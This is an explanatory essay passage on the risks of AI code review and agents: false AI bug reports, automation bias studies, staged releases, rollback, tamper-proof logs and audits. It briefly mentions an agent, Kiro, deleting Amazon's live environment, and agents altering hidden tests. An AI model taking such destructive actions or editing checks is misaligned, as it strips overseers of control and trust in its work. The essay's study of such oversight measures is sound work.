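AI reviewers help, but they also create work. Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, describes Sashiko, an AI that reviews patches on many of the kernel's mailing lists. It finds real bugs, but in difficult parts of the kernel it also reports bugs based on hardware details that don't exist. These false reports are plausible enough that a maintainer has to spend time disproving them. Tabba argues that such a report does more harm than a missed bug. This can't be true when the missed bug is a serious security flaw, but a reviewer that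 raises too many false alarms will teach people to ignore the real ones. According to Posch, the kernel's developers run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented findings.

More reliable reviewers bring the opposite danger, *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automatic system's recommendations without checking them. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, its users noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it in about 65% of cases, although accurate gauges showed that it was wrong.

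The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task, so the figures may not apply to experienced programmers. But when Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010, they found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Telling engineers to be careful is therefore unlikely to prevent it either.

Anthropic's figures show what this could mean for code. Suppose 30 changes contain bugs that would cause incidents, and the automatic reviewer flags a third of them, passing the other 20. An engineer who looks closely only at flagged changes will approve those 20, and the records will show that both a machine and a person checked them.

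In October 2026 Torvalds submitted ten patches to speed up the reading of one file by many processors at once. According to Slashdot, Claude Code wrote the implementation and tests and reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the speed tests himself. Other reviewers then found a timing fault. Torvalds understands the kernel as well as anyone, but his approval alone was not enough. The public review worked because other people had the knowledge and the freedom to disagree with him.

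### Controls that don't depend on reading

Organisations can limit the damage from a bad approval without rereading the code. The easiest way is to restrict what an agent may do. An agent that writes the payment program doesn't need permission to release it, alter the hidden tests or delete the live system. The kernel's rule that an AI assistant must never send anything itself is one such restriction, and similar limits would have stopped Kiro from deleting Amazon's live environment. But they don't help when a permitted action is harmful, such as releasing a mistaken overdraft rule through the proper channels.

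A *staged release* gives a new version to a few users first. If a fault affects a share *p* of payments, the chance that at least one of *n* trial payments goes wrong is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day and sends 10,000 of them (1%) through the new version. If the fault affects one payment in 1,000, about ten will go wrong, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. If the bank had released the version to everyone, about 1,000 payments would have gone wrong that day. If the fault affects only one payment in a million, the trial has a 1% chance of revealing it.

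A trial without failures is weaker evidence than it may seem. If none of *n* payments goes wrong, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 10,000 payments, that limit is 0.03%, which could still mean 300 bad payments a day if the bank handles a million. The calculation also assumes that the trial resembles later use, and a trial in June doesn't test what happens when the clocks go back in October.

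The bank also needs a way to detect failures from outside the payment program, such as comparing its balances with the shops' records every night, because the program would record a request for −£50 as a success.

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers worldwide. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and many wouldn't start until somebody repaired them by hand. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for this kind of update. Engineers need to test rollback in advance, including after a crash, because the failure may disable whatever would restore the old version.

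Rollback restores the old software but doesn't reverse what the new version has already done. The bank may still have to recover money after returning to yesterday's payment rule, and restoring a pacemaker's old timing won't help a patient who has already been hurt. In a staged release, the first patients are exposed to any faults before everyone else, so the company needs strong evidence before even one of them receives the change. This is a good reason to apply the strictest checks to pacemakers before release, however good the monitoring is afterwards.

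To be able to find out what went wrong, the bank should log the request for each change, the model and instructions used, the test results, the person who approved it and the exact version released. Agents should be able to add to this log but not alter or delete it. If the same kind of fault keeps appearing, the bank can then look up which model wrote the code and find other changes made in the same way. The kernel's developers gave up a simple way of doing this when they dropped the tag, but they lost little because so few people had used it.

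An independent auditor can test whether people understand the changes they approve by picking, say, 60 approved changes at random and asking the people responsible to explain each one. If one approval in 20 came from somebody who didn't understand the change, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one such case. For the two-person software factory that accepted 931 changes in November, the sample would be about 6% of them. The auditor has to choose the sample, because engineers could otherwise pick the changes they understood best.

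The auditor could also add harmless but faulty changes to the approval queue, with safeguards to keep them out of the released product. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. If engineers approve 15 of 20 planted faults, their managers will know that human approval is catching very little. The managers could then give each person fewer changes to approve, or stop counting approval as a safeguard and pay for better tests.
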